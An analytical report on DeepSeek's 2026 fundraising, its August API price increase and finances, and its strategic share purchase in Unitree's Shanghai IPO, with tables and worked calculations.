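On 6 August DeepSeek was still trying to raise $8 billion, although Dina's article was titled *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker*. No report named an investor who had signed, and Bloomberg cautioned that the size, timing and list of investors could still change. Dina describes the situation correctly in the article itself and includes Bloomberg's caution. The sale closed in October, at about twice the planned size.

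The dollar figure, "close to $8 billion", is also a little high. At the exchange rate that turns 500 billion yuan into $74 billion, 50 billion yuan is $7.4 billion. The figure may have been rounded up, or Bloomberg's sources may have meant a slightly larger target of up to 54 billion yuan.

### How much the price had risen

The 500 billion yuan valuation in the August terms did not include the new money, though some reports, including Dina's, do not specify this. Caijing's sources gave it as a pre-money valuation, and TechNode described it as the company's value before the financing. At the end of August, China Money Network (2026), summarising reports by the Wall Street Journal and the South China Morning Post, gave about $74 billion before the investment and around $81 billion after it. The $7 billion difference is roughly the amount DeepSeek was trying to raise.

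| Reported | Amount sought | Valuation | State of the talks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | not given | about $70 billion, pre-money | preliminary | Jiang |
| 25 July | at least 10 billion yuan | at least 480 billion yuan, pre-money | paused | Fan and Li |
| 5 August | 50 billion yuan | about 500 billion yuan, pre-money | restarted, signing planned for late August | IT Home |
| 6 August | close to $8 billion | about 500 billion yuan | restarted, terms still open | Dina |
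| 29 August | about 50 billion yuan | about 500 billion yuan, pre-money | close to signing | China Money Network |

Between July and August the target grew by as much as fivefold, but the valuation rose by only about 4%. The leak and the pause did not force DeepSeek to lower its price. The real change in its plans may have been smaller than the targets suggest, because "at least 10 billion" was a minimum, and Fan and Li noted that the final amount could go higher if more investors signed.

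To see how far the price had moved since June, the right comparison is between the post-money valuation of the first round and the pre-money valuation of the second. Both describe the same company with the same shares, after the first investors had paid and before the next ones did. Korrun's filing gives 350.88 billion yuan for the first round:

500 ÷ 350.88 = 1.425

Each existing share was therefore worth about 42% more at the August price, less than two months after the first round closed. Korrun's indirect stake, which it had bought for 40 million yuan, would have been worth 57 million, though Korrun could not sell it. The pre-money valuation rose 67% between the two rounds, from 300 billion to 500 billion yuan, but part of that increase was the cash raised in the first round.

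The 42% rise is based on the filing, but several Chinese reports start from a different valuation. Zhang and Tencent Technology both put the first round's pre-money valuation at 367.5 billion yuan. Huxiu breaks that figure down into a pre-money valuation of 350 billion and a new employee share option pool worth 5% of that, or 17.5 billion. It puts the post-money valuation at close to 400 billion, which would make the rise to August only about 25%.

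Monolith's purchase is hard to reconcile with that, because its fund would have received a smaller stake at 400 billion. Most likely, 350 billion was the valuation after the investment, and someone mistook it for the valuation before it. The options may still matter, because if the 500 billion valuation in August included a pool of that size and the 350.88 billion valuation did not, the price per share rose about 36%.

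In August, 500 billion yuan was only an asking price. No one had yet invested at that valuation, as investors had at the June one.

### The investors in the late-August talks

By the last week of August, China Money Network had listed three existing shareholders that were taking part again: CATL, Monolith and Shixiang. DeepSeek was also talking to CPE, a private equity firm, to the venture capital firm Legend Capital, and to Stony Creek Capital, which invests in semiconductor companies. The list also included funds tied to the chipmaker GigaDevice and state investors from Hefei, a city in eastern China.

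The last few names probably overlap. Huxiu describes Shixi Capital, whose Chinese name means "stone creek", as a semiconductor investment firm that GigaDevice started. It is almost certainly the same firm as Stony Creek, so counting Stony Creek and the GigaDevice funds separately may count some of the money twice. GigaDevice's chairman, Zhu Yiming, also founded the Hefei-based memory-chip maker CXMT, so the chip investors and the Hefei state funds may have come to the talks through the same connections.

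The list dates from the negotiations and includes both investors who had agreed to take part and others still in talks. China Money Network took it from two newspapers, whose sources expected the deal to close before the end of August. DeepSeek did not complete the deal until 22 October.

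## August 2026: higher API prices and what DeepSeek earns

While DeepSeek was asking investors for 50 billion yuan, it also raised the prices of its V4 models. It announced the increase on 13 August, and the new prices took effect at midnight on 17 August, Beijing time. Customers now paid between 1.5 and 12 times as much as before, depending on the kind of token and the time of day. Later that month the press, citing unnamed people, published the first detailed account of DeepSeek's finances, with revenue of 475 million yuan and a loss of 715 million yuan for the first seven months of the year.

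### From a discount to a price rise

In April DeepSeek launched V4 Pro, the larger V4 model, at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, and soon offered 75% off. In May it said it would keep the lower prices after the promotion ended on 31 May. Those prices are $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output, according to devtake (2026), a website that quotes DeepSeek's notice. In the quoted notice, DeepSeek said only that it would adjust the price to a quarter of the original, though the press called the discount permanent.

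DeepSeek had already cut the price of cached input to a tenth of its previous level in April. Cached input is text the model has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. DeepSeek stores the results of that processing, so reusing the text costs much less.

DeepSeek first signalled higher prices at the end of June, when it announced a surcharge for busy hours. *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reported that V4 Pro output would cost $1.77 per million tokens at those times, about twice the normal price. The surcharge was due to start in mid-July with the official version of V4, but the official V4 Pro only came out on 13 August. DeepSeek (2026) presented peak and off-peak rates as new in its announcement that day, so the June surcharge probably never took effect.

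On 6 August DeepSeek warned of a much larger change. Its developer documentation told customers to expect a "significant increase" in API prices in the near future and to plan their usage accordingly, as *DeepSeek warns of ‘significant’ price hike for its API services* (2026) reported. Accounts differ on whether the warning came before or after the funding round restarted because they count from different reports of the restart. Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* dates Caijing's report to 4 August, two days before the warning, while Bloomberg's report came out on the same day as the warning. DeepSeek has not said when the talks resumed.

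The table shows prices in dollars per million tokens. The old prices come from DeepSeek's product page and the new ones from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

| Model and type of token | Before | New off-peak price | New peak price | Peak price as a multiple of the old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, cached input | 0.0028 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 5.0 |
| V4 Flash, uncached input | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 3.1 |
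| V4 Flash, output | 0.28 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 4.7 |
| V4 Pro, cached input | 0.003625 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 12.1 |
| V4 Pro, uncached input | 0.435 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 3.0 |
| V4 Pro, output | 0.87 | 1.98 | 3.96 | 4.6 |

Peak prices apply on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, which is 35 of the 168 hours in a week. American customers pay the lower rate for most of their working day, but European customers pay the higher rate for most of the morning.

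News reports gave very different figures for the same rise. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) used the steepest increase, in the price of cached V4 Pro input, which rose from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan. Bloomberg's report, republished by Fortune as *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026), said prices would more than quadruple, which is true of output at peak hours. A later figure of 2.3 to 4.5 times matches the change in V4 Pro's output price in yuan, with the lower number for off-peak hours and the higher for peak hours.

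For V4 Pro, the rise largely cancelled the 75% discount. Compared with the April launch, output cost 14% more at peak and 43% less off-peak, while uncached input cost 24% less even at peak. Customers who had built products around the June prices faced far bigger bills.

### One customer's bill

Suppose a company uses V4 Pro to run a coding agent, a program that works through a software task in many steps. The agent sends much of the same material back to the model at each step, so most of its input is cached. In a month it uses 900 million tokens of cached input, 100 million of uncached input and 50 million of output. The bill at the old prices was:

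900 × $0.003625 + 100 × $0.435 + 50 × $0.87 = $90.26

The next table compares this with the cost of the same usage at later prices, including those of two newer models.

| Model and price | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, old price | $3.26 | $43.50 | $43.50 | $90.26 |
| V4 Pro, new off-peak price | $19.80 | $66.00 | $99.00 | $184.80 |
| V4 Pro, new peak price | $39.60 | $132.00 | $198.00 | $369.60 |
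| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $2.70 | $15.00 | $30.00 | $47.70 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $5.40 | $30.00 | $60.00 | $95.40 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | $9.00 | $10.00 | $25.00 | $44.00 |

If the agent works only in Chinese office hours, the bill roughly quadruples. If it runs evenly around the clock, about a fifth of its usage falls in peak hours and the company pays about $223, or 2.5 times the old bill. Cached input still makes up only about a tenth of the total, even though its price rose twelvefold.

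DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, less than four weeks after the rise. DeepSeek (2026) said the model's more efficient design made it cheaper to run, and that the company was passing the savings on to customers. A V4 Pro customer who switched to V4.1 Flash would pay about as much at peak as before August, and about half as much off-peak. V4 Flash customers paid $30.52 for the same usage before August, so they would pay over 50% more even at V4.1 Flash's off-peak price.

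DeepSeek planned to move all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash on 14 September, but dropped the plan before that date. V4 Pro stayed available at its August prices, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a guide from a company that sells access to AI models.

### How the prices compare with competitors'

DeepSeek's larger model, V4 Pro, remained much cheaper than the most expensive alternatives. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels*. Kimi K3's output price was 17 times V4 Pro's before the rise and just under four times V4 Pro's new peak price. For Fable 5, the ratio fell from 57 to 13.

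However, those models aren't direct substitutes. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that Kimi K3 scored 57, V4 Flash's July version 50 and V4 Pro's April version 44 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Some customers will pay more for a model that completes more of their tasks.

DeepSeek's price advantage over inexpensive models was smaller. In the same tests, the July version of V4 Flash cost about $0.03 per task at DeepSeek's old prices, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which had a similar score, cost $0.05. With the increases in the first table, V4 Flash would cost roughly $0.05 to $0.08 per task off-peak and $0.09 to $0.15 at peak, leaving it without a clear price advantage over Luna.

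OpenAI then priced GPT-6 Luna, on sale since 22 September, at $0.10 for uncached input and $0.50 for output. For the coding agent, Luna is slightly cheaper than V4.1 Flash off-peak and less than half the price at peak times. Yotta Labs notes that DeepSeek still charges less for cached input, so an agent that relied even more heavily on cached input could be cheaper to run on V4.1 Flash. The comparison also assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for the same work, which is rarely exactly true.

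### Revenue, loss and margins

Korrun had kept DeepSeek's revenue and profit out of its July filing, but The Information published some of those numbers on 25 August in *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, citing two people with knowledge of the company's financial data. DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, so its average monthly revenue had grown about seventeenfold.

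DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan in those seven months, after losing 935 million in all of 2025, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, which summarises the same report. Total costs, roughly estimated by adding revenue to the loss, rose from about 82 million yuan a month in 2025 to about 170 million in 2026. Revenue grew much faster than costs but from a far lower base, so the monthly loss widened from 78 million yuan to 102 million.

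The 50 billion yuan from DeepSeek's first round would cover losses of 102 million yuan a month for about 40 years. The company wanted the money mainly for equipment and staff it did not yet have. A large chip purchase reduces its cash at once but adds to its reported loss only gradually, because accountants spread the price of a chip over the years it is in use.

DeepSeek's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, was 44.6% overall and 82.9% on API sales. The API margin reflects only the cost of answering paying customers' requests. The overall margin also reflects other direct costs, of which the free chatbot is probably the largest. The chatbot has no advertising and earns no money, and nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API, according to Zhang Yaqi in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. Gross margin normally excludes the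 costs of research, training new models and administration.

Treating all revenue as API revenue gives a rough breakdown of where the money went:

| January to July 2026 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 |
| Cost of serving API customers (17.1% of revenue) | −81 |
| Other direct costs, probably mostly the free chatbot | −182 |
| Gross profit (44.6% of revenue) | 212 |
| Research, training, administration and other items | −927 |
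| Net loss | −715 |

By this estimate, DeepSeek's other direct costs were more than twice the cost of serving paying customers. Without the chatbot, it would still have lost more than 500 million yuan, because most of its spending went to developing new models and running the company.

The API margin also depends on how long DeepSeek assumes its chips will last. Assuming six years instead of three halves the chip expense it records each year, which raises the margin without any change in the business. None of the reports includes the period DeepSeek uses.

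Zhang Yaqi wrote that DeepSeek's 82.9% was higher than the margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, but DeepSeek's 44.6% is the fairer comparison because The Information gave company-wide margins for those two. That put DeepSeek between OpenAI, at 39% in the first quarter, and Anthropic, which expected 63% for 2026, up from 40% in 2025. DeepSeek's business was far smaller than theirs, with Anthropic's revenue reaching $11.5 billion in the second quarter alone.

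### Reconciling the revenue figures

In mid-July, The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $400 million to $500 million. That is hard to reconcile with $70.7 million for seven months, which is about $121 million annualised.

Fast growth can explain much of the gap. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates DeepSeek's 2025 revenue at about $7 million, roughly $0.6 million a month. DeepSeek released V4 in late April, and sales may have risen steeply afterwards. At an annualised rate of $400 million to $500 million, revenue in July alone would have been $33 million to $42 million. The other six months would then have averaged $5 million to $6 million, which is plausible for a company growing so quickly.

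The July report came out in the middle of the month, so it could not have used July's full revenue. If it used June's, then revenue for June and July together would have been at least $67 million, assuming sales didn't fall. That would leave at most $4 million for January to May combined, less than $1 million a month, even though V4 was on sale throughout May. At the top of the range, revenue for June and July alone would have exceeded the seven-month total.

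The July figure may instead have come from a few strong weeks, or it may have included money that customers had paid but not yet used. DeepSeek deducts API charges from balances that customers top up in advance, and a company normally records such payments as revenue only when customers use the service. No report says whether DeepSeek's sources counted the money when customers paid it or when they used it.

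On 24 September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported that DeepSeek's annualised revenue had doubled to $1 billion. That implies about $83 million a month, more than the company had earned in the first seven months of the year combined. Liang had given the figure at a recent meeting with investors and said the price rise had not driven customers away.

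The higher prices alone could account for this growth. The coding agent's bill at least doubled for the same usage, so revenue would have doubled even if customers had used no more tokens, and could have doubled even if usage had fallen somewhat. Liang was still raising money, so he had an interest in describing demand as strong. His account may well be right, but the revenue figure doesn't confirm it.

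### The valuation compared with revenue

Investors often compare young companies by dividing their valuation by their annualised revenue. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO* calculated a multiple of about 148 for DeepSeek in July:

$74 billion ÷ $0.5 billion = 148

The valuation-to-revenue multiple depends heavily on the revenue figure. It is about 610 using $121 million, which annualises average revenue from January to July, and 74 using the $1 billion reported in September, with the valuation still at 500 billion yuan.

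Even a multiple of 74 is high compared with other AI companies. Zhipu reported annualised revenue of $1.8 billion, according to Zhang Yaqi. Its market value in June was $95 billion, which would give a multiple of about 53. But the two figures are about three months apart, and its share price may have moved a lot in between. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had annualised revenue of $800 million in August, so it would have to be worth $59 billion to match DeepSeek's September multiple.

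Anthropic and OpenAI are much further from a valuation of 74 times annualized revenue, meaning quarterly revenue multiplied by four. At that multiple, Anthropic would be worth $3.4 trillion, based on annualized second-quarter revenue of $46 billion. OpenAI would be worth $1.7 trillion, based on first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion before annualizing. At DeepSeek's July multiple of 148, both valuations would double.

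A high multiple makes sense if investors expect revenue to grow very quickly, as DeepSeek's had. But growth from higher prices is harder to repeat than growth from new customers, and DeepSeek began cutting prices again in September. Liang also told investors that raising revenue was not a priority. DeepSeek used more than 70% of its computing power to train new models and less than 30% to run existing ones, so investors who paid 74 times revenue were betting mainly on models it had not yet built.

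### Why DeepSeek raised its prices

DeepSeek could already cover the cost of serving its API customers, so that cost can't be the reason for the price increase. Its gross margin was 82.9%, which means it spent about 17 yuan on direct costs for every 100 yuan customers paid. If prices double and usage stays the same, the margin rises to more than 91%.

A general rise in Chinese AI prices is the weakest explanation for DeepSeek's increase. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Announces API Price Hike* (2026), Chinese companies had led a wave of price cuts earlier in the year, and large American companies had joined in. DeepSeek raised its prices against that trend, though Kimi K3's much higher price shows that at least one Chinese company could charge more for a strong model.

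Several reports connected the price increase to DeepSeek's need for money. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) described Chinese technology companies as caught between their reputation for low prices and the need to earn money, and Asia Business Daily said the increase was mainly meant to raise money. But it would bring in little compared with the funding round. An extra $500 million a year is about 3.4 billion yuan, or 7% of what DeepSeek was seeking from investors.

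The effect on its accounts could have been much larger. Revenue of $83 million a month is about 560 million yuan, more than three times DeepSeek's average monthly costs from January to July. If costs had stayed at that level, the company would have become profitable, which would help it to list in Shanghai. Rai noted that Liang had to weigh investors' expectations against expansion for the first time. The warning came within two days of the first report that the funding round had restarted. The timing may mean that the two were linked, but it is equally consistent with a shortage of computing power.

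DeepSeek in effect cited that shortage when it said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". Its chips can handle only a limited number of requests at once. If customers pay less at night, some will postpone work that isn't urgent, and DeepSeek can serve more customers with the same machines. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compared the earlier June plan to how electricity companies and cloud providers charge. Demand had also just jumped. DeepSeek released the July version of V4 Flash six days before the warning, and TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) described it as the fastest-growing model ever by token usage.

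DeepSeek also raised off-peak prices, which it didn't need to do to move work to quieter hours. The surcharge planned in June, which applied only at busy times, would have been enough for that. By August, DeepSeek either had too little capacity at all hours or also wanted more revenue. The shortage was partly its own choice, because it could have given customers some of the computing power it used for training. By charging them more, it could limit demand and keep that computing power for research.

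The September price cut fits the capacity explanation better than the financial one. DeepSeek lowered its prices once it had a model that needed less computing power per request, even though it was still raising money and preparing to list. A company mainly trying to improve its accounts would have had good reason to keep the savings.

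## August 2026: the stake in Unitree

On 6 August, Unitree published the list of strategic investors in its IPO. DeepSeek had bought 933,399 shares at 150.80 yuan each, for 140.8 million yuan ($20.8 million), and had promised not to sell them for 36 months. Unitree's shares closed at 845 yuan on 19 August, their first day of trading, which made the stake worth about 789 million yuan on paper. The two companies also signed a memorandum on working together, but its reported terms contain no orders, projects or dates.

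The share numbers, the price and the lock-ups come from Unitree's official announcements. Details of the memorandum come from press accounts of the verification report on the investors and from answers by Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, at an online roadshow on 7 August.

### How a strategic placement works

Unitree sold its new shares through three channels, according to its issuance announcement in China Securities Journal (2026). It set aside 20% of the 40.45 million shares for strategic investors. It initially assigned 80% of the rest to institutions such as funds and insurers, which bid on the price, and 20% to the public. Members of the public apply for lots of 500 shares and enter a lottery if applications exceed the shares available.

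Strategic investors take no part in the bidding. Unitree's strategic investors had to pay by 5 August, the day the institutions submitted their bids. Unitree and its sponsor, CITIC Securities, did not set the price until 6 August. (A sponsor is the securities firm that prepares a company's IPO and vouches for it to the exchange.) Each strategic investor therefore commits a maximum sum before it knows the price and gets back whatever is not used.

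DeepSeek's maximum investment in Unitree was 155 million yuan, according to Ifeng's *DeepSeek投资宇树科技1.4亿元* (2026), which the technology outlet Bianews uploaded to the site. DeepSeek spent 90.8% of that. Four other corporate investors each spent 136.2 million yuan, or 90.8% of 150 million. The matching percentages suggest that the outside investors wanted more shares than Unitree had reserved, and that Unitree cut their orders by the same proportion.

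A guaranteed allocation was very valuable in this IPO because institutions asked for about 2,600 times the shares available to them. If shares had been allotted in proportion to bids, an account that bid for the maximum of 12.5 million would have received fewer than 5,000.

The public's chances were no better. Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path* that about 9.78 million accounts applied. Demand was so high that Unitree had to move some of the institutions' shares to the public, but the public still had only about 19,400 lots, enough for at most one account in 500.

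### Who qualifies, and what Unitree wanted from them

Four kinds of investor took part in the placement. A subsidiary of the sponsor had to buy 2% of the issue, so that the firm selling the shares also risked its own money. Unitree's executives and core staff invested through two special plans. Large insurers and national investment funds may take part if they intend to hold for the long term, and the National Social Security Fund invested on that basis. DeepSeek was in the fourth category, large companies that have a strategic partnership with the issuer or a "long-term vision" of one.

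Unitree wanted more than money from companies in that category. Its announcement lists three criteria: an investor might buy robots or bring in customers that would, be able to do serious research with Unitree, or open up its own industry and client network so that Unitree would spend less on finding buyers. For the research criterion, the announcement specifically mentions leading developers of large AI models. DeepSeek fits that criterion closely but barely fits the other two.

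The sponsor and a law firm must check that each investor qualifies, and a cooperation agreement can serve as evidence. In 2022 Deheng Law Offices cited one in a legal opinion on the STAR Market IPO of CloudWalk, an AI company. CloudWalk's partner, part of the state-owned group behind a Shanghai technology park, provided young companies with services that included office space, funding and introductions to suppliers and customers. Because such an agreement helps an investor get into a placement, the existence of DeepSeek's memorandum is weak evidence of how much work the two companies will do together.

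China Securities Journal published the full list of buyers. China Economic Review's *Unitree Robotics prices Shanghai IPO as RMB 61 BN* (2026) identifies the parent companies of several of the less familiar buyers.

| Investor | Shares | Cost (million yuan) | Lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 933,399 | 140.8 | 36 months |
| National Social Security Fund (three portfolios) | 933,402 | 140.8 | 12 months |
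| Kunlun Capital (China National Petroleum) | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| China Southern Power Grid's investment arm | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Tianyi Capital (China Telecom) | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Shanghai Qishan (Tencent) | 903,290 | 136.2 | at least 12 months |
| CITIC Securities Investment (sponsor's subsidiary) | 808,928 | 122.0 | 24 months |
| Unitree staff plan 1 | 1,356,100 | 204.5 | 12 months |
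| Unitree staff plan 2 | 444,297 | 67.0 | 36 months |
| Total | 8,089,286 | 1,219.9 | |

The social security fund received three more shares than DeepSeek, so the two were effectively tied as the largest outside investors. Tencent's lock-up ends 12 months after the listing or 36 months after a Tencent company first bought Unitree shares, whichever is later.

Only DeepSeek and the smaller staff plan accepted a flat 36-month period, which ends in August 2029. Song says DeepSeek itself chose the longer period. Unitree gave no reason for it in its announcement.

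### How much of Unitree DeepSeek owns

The announcement prints 2.31% next to DeepSeek's name, and it is easy to mistake this for DeepSeek's share of Unitree. It is a share of the new stock, which makes up only a tenth of the company. The same 933,399 shares give three different percentages:

- 933,399 ÷ 8,089,286 = 11.5% of the strategic placement
- 933,399 ÷ 40,446,434 = 2.31% of the shares sold in the IPO
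- 933,399 ÷ 404,464,340 = 0.23% of Unitree

The Ifeng article describes the 2.31% as a share of the placement, which is wrong by a factor of five. Treating it as a share of the whole company is wrong by a factor of ten. A 2.31% stake in Unitree would have cost 1.41 billion yuan at the IPO price.

DeepSeek's 0.23% stake gives it almost no influence over Unitree. After the IPO, Wang directly owns 21.4% of the company but controls 65.3% of the votes, through shares that carry extra votes and a staff shareholding vehicle. Song found no public sign that DeepSeek had obtained a board seat or any other role in running Unitree. Neither Wang nor Unitree appears among DeepSeek's disclosed shareholders.

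The purchase was tiny compared with DeepSeek's fundraising, but its cost was equal to 30% of DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of the year.

DeepSeek itself made the investment, rather than Liang personally or a fund associated with him, as DIGITIMES's *What the DeepSeek-Unitree tie-up reveals about China's hard-tech financing* (2026) points out. All of DeepSeek's shareholders, including the outsiders who joined in June, therefore share any gain or loss, although in practice Liang made the decision to invest.

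### Unitree's IPO

The Shanghai exchange accepted Unitree's application in March 2026, its listing committee approved the IPO on 1 June, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission registered it a month later. Unitree had planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan but raised 6.1 billion, or 5.9 billion after fees, at a price that valued the company at 61 billion yuan.

Unitree had revenue of 1.699 billion yuan in 2025 and a gross margin of 60% in its core business, according to Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026). The same report gives a net profit of 590 million yuan, excluding one-off items. The press mostly quoted a price of 219 times earnings, which includes those items. Dividing the valuation by 219.23 gives a net profit of only about 278 million yuan. Without the one-off items, the multiple is 103. Issuers have to publish both multiples.

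Most reports compared Unitree's price-earnings ratio of 219 with an industry average of 38.56. That average covers general equipment manufacturing, which includes businesses growing much more slowly than humanoid robot makers. Because the closest listed competitors, UBTech and Dobot, were losing money and had no price-earnings ratio, Unitree's announcement compared the companies by sales. Unitree's IPO price was 35.9 times its 2025 revenue, while the other two traded at an average of 19.7 times. Unitree was expensive on either measure, but its premium over these competitors was about 80%, much smaller than the more than fivefold gap in the headlines.

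Unitree's growth had slowed by the time of the sale. Ifeng reported that revenue in the first quarter of 2026 rose 68.5% from a year earlier, but profit excluding one-off items fell 52.6% to 40.3 million yuan because the company spent more on research and marketing. Unitree expected first-half revenue of 1.05 to 1.13 billion yuan, according to People's Daily Online's *中国のロボット企業・宇樹科技が上場へ DeepSeekに93.3万株を割り当て* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026) put the actual figure slightly higher, at about 1.15 billion yuan, up 48.5%. The United States accounted for 13.3% of sales in 2025, and Unitree warned investors that it might not get permission to sell future robots there.

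### The first day of trading

Unitree's shares opened at 1,100 yuan on 19 August, more than seven times the issue price. They closed at 845 yuan, a gain of 460%, as Yan (2026), in *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry*, reported. At that price DeepSeek's holding was worth:

933,399 × 845 = 788.7 million yuan, or about $117 million

DeepSeek's paper gain was 648 million yuan, more than its revenue for January to July and not far below its loss for the same months. It can't sell the shares before August 2029, and this three-year restriction makes them worth less than their market price. However, the price would have to fall 82% from that first close before DeepSeek lost money.

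Part of the jump came from how the IPO was priced. The organisers throw out the highest bids, about 3% of the total by volume, and institutions that bid below the final price get nothing. Institutions therefore have a reason to guess what everyone else will bid. After the exclusions, 11,052 of the 11,689 remaining accounts had bid between 150.80 and 152.94 yuan, a range so narrow that it is hard to explain as thousands of independent valuations of the company. Institutions also didn't have to put down any money when they applied, which made it easy to place very large orders.

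The closing price wasn't a firm valuation either. It gave Unitree a market value of 341.8 billion yuan, nearly as much as investors had valued DeepSeek at in June. But the strategic investors' shares, the older shareholders' shares and a tenth of the institutions' allocation were under lock-up. Only about 30 million shares, or 7.4% of the company, could be traded that day, and buyers competing for this small supply set the price. At the close, Unitree traded at more than 1,200 times its 2025 earnings, including one-off items.

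### What the two companies agreed

Wang called the agreement a "memorandum of strategic cooperation" and named three areas of work, according to Yicai's *宇树科技王兴兴：公司与DeepSeek将在AGI、高性能通用机器人、AI大模型三方面开展重点合作* (2026). National Business Daily's *王兴兴回应DeepSeek参与宇树科技IPO战略配售* (2026) carried his description, at the same roadshow, of the technical support DeepSeek would offer. The two purchasing clauses come from the Ifeng article, which cites the filing.

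| Clause | Reported content | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Joint research directed at AGI | Projects, budget, ownership of results |
| Robots | "Deep cooperation" on high-performance general-purpose robots | Which robots, and when |
| AI models | "Deep cooperation" on large AI models | Whether the companies will train a model together |
| Technical support | DeepSeek offers competitive terms and help with model architecture, computing clusters and, "if any", running data centres | Prices and amounts, which depend on Unitree's needs |
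| Unitree's purchases | Unitree gives DeepSeek priority when it buys model training services and technical solutions | Any minimum order |
| DeepSeek's purchases | DeepSeek gives Unitree priority when it buys robots or explores uses of AI in robots | Any minimum order |

The share purchase is the firm part of the deal. DeepSeek signed a placement agreement, paid in full by 5 August, and gave a public undertaking on the lock-up.

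The memorandum is much looser. A memorandum can contain binding clauses, but the reported ones set no amount, price or deadline that either company could enforce. The purchasing clauses sound the most concrete, and Ifeng calls them a procurement agreement, but a promise to give a supplier priority means little without a rule for what happens when a rival is cheaper or better. In its criteria for investors that are also potential customers, Unitree asks for priority only where conditions are comparable. If the DeepSeek clauses work the same way, they would matter only when competing offers are similar.

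Some accounts also make claims about data that go beyond the public documents. The Ifeng article describes the data from Unitree's robots as Unitree's contribution in exchange for access to DeepSeek's training services. Song, who worked from the verification report, found nothing in the public documents that obliges Unitree to share such data or commits the companies to training a particular model together. His reading is safer because it relies only on what the two companies have disclosed.

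Unitree also works with other companies that develop models for robots. In January 2026 Tencent's robotics laboratory agreed to supply Unitree with models for planning and perception, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Technology and Tencent Robotics X Lab Form a Strategic Partnership*. In June Nvidia announced a system for researchers that combines Unitree's H2 humanoid with Nvidia's chips and robot models, as China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026) reported. Competing with Tencent is especially awkward for DeepSeek because Tencent is its largest outside investor and bought almost as many Unitree shares as DeepSeek did in the same placement.

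### Why DeepSeek bought the shares

The purchase does not appear to be mainly a financial investment, although Liang made his career in a hedge fund and a guaranteed allocation in such a popular IPO was valuable before trading began. An investor seeking a quick profit would have wanted the 12-month lock-up that the state companies got, rather than DeepSeek's longer one. The amounts are also too small to matter much to DeepSeek's finances. Even the first day's paper gain equals only 1.3% of what it had raised in June.

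Unitree's IPO may not have been the first that Liang took part in that summer. In mid-July National Business Daily reported that he had subscribed to the IPO of the memory-chip maker CXMT. A stake in CXMT would make obvious business sense for DeepSeek, because AI computers need large amounts of memory. However, the report named Liang, not DeepSeek, and the Chinese term it used, *daxin*, covers any application for new shares, including an ordinary bid by a fund. The report doesn't establish that DeepSeek received a strategic placement like the one at Unitree. Three weeks later, Song wrote that DeepSeek had rarely appeared as an investor.

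Alternatively, DeepSeek may have wanted to show support for the government's industrial policy. China Daily's *Unitree gets regulatory nod for landmark IPO* (2026) presented the regulator's approval as part of an effort to direct capital-market money towards advanced technology. DeepSeek invested alongside the social security fund and three state-owned groups, which together took 45% of the placement. It also had a reason to want goodwill, since it was preparing for its own IPO and would need the same regulator's approval.

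All of that shows a possible motive, but not that an official asked DeepSeek to invest or that DeepSeek expected anything in return. A private company can buy shares alongside state funds simply because it wants the shares. The benefit to Unitree is clearer. Caixin's *Unitree Robotics Prices Shanghai IPO at 61 Billion Yuan Valuation* (2026) described Chinese robot start-ups as racing to raise money before a shakeout that many investors expected. Backing from China's best-known AI laboratory helps a company stand out at such a time.

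The partnership is the best explanation for the long lock-up, even though the memorandum is vague. Unitree admitted in its prospectus that it had not yet used its own general-purpose AI model in its robots on a large scale. It planned to spend 2.02 billion yuan of the IPO money on developing such models, almost half of the original budget. If a tenth of that went to DeepSeek, it would receive 202 million yuan, more than it paid for its shares. DeepSeek would also gain a nearby robot maker willing to try out its models, which fits the interest in robots that Liang expressed in leaked remarks.

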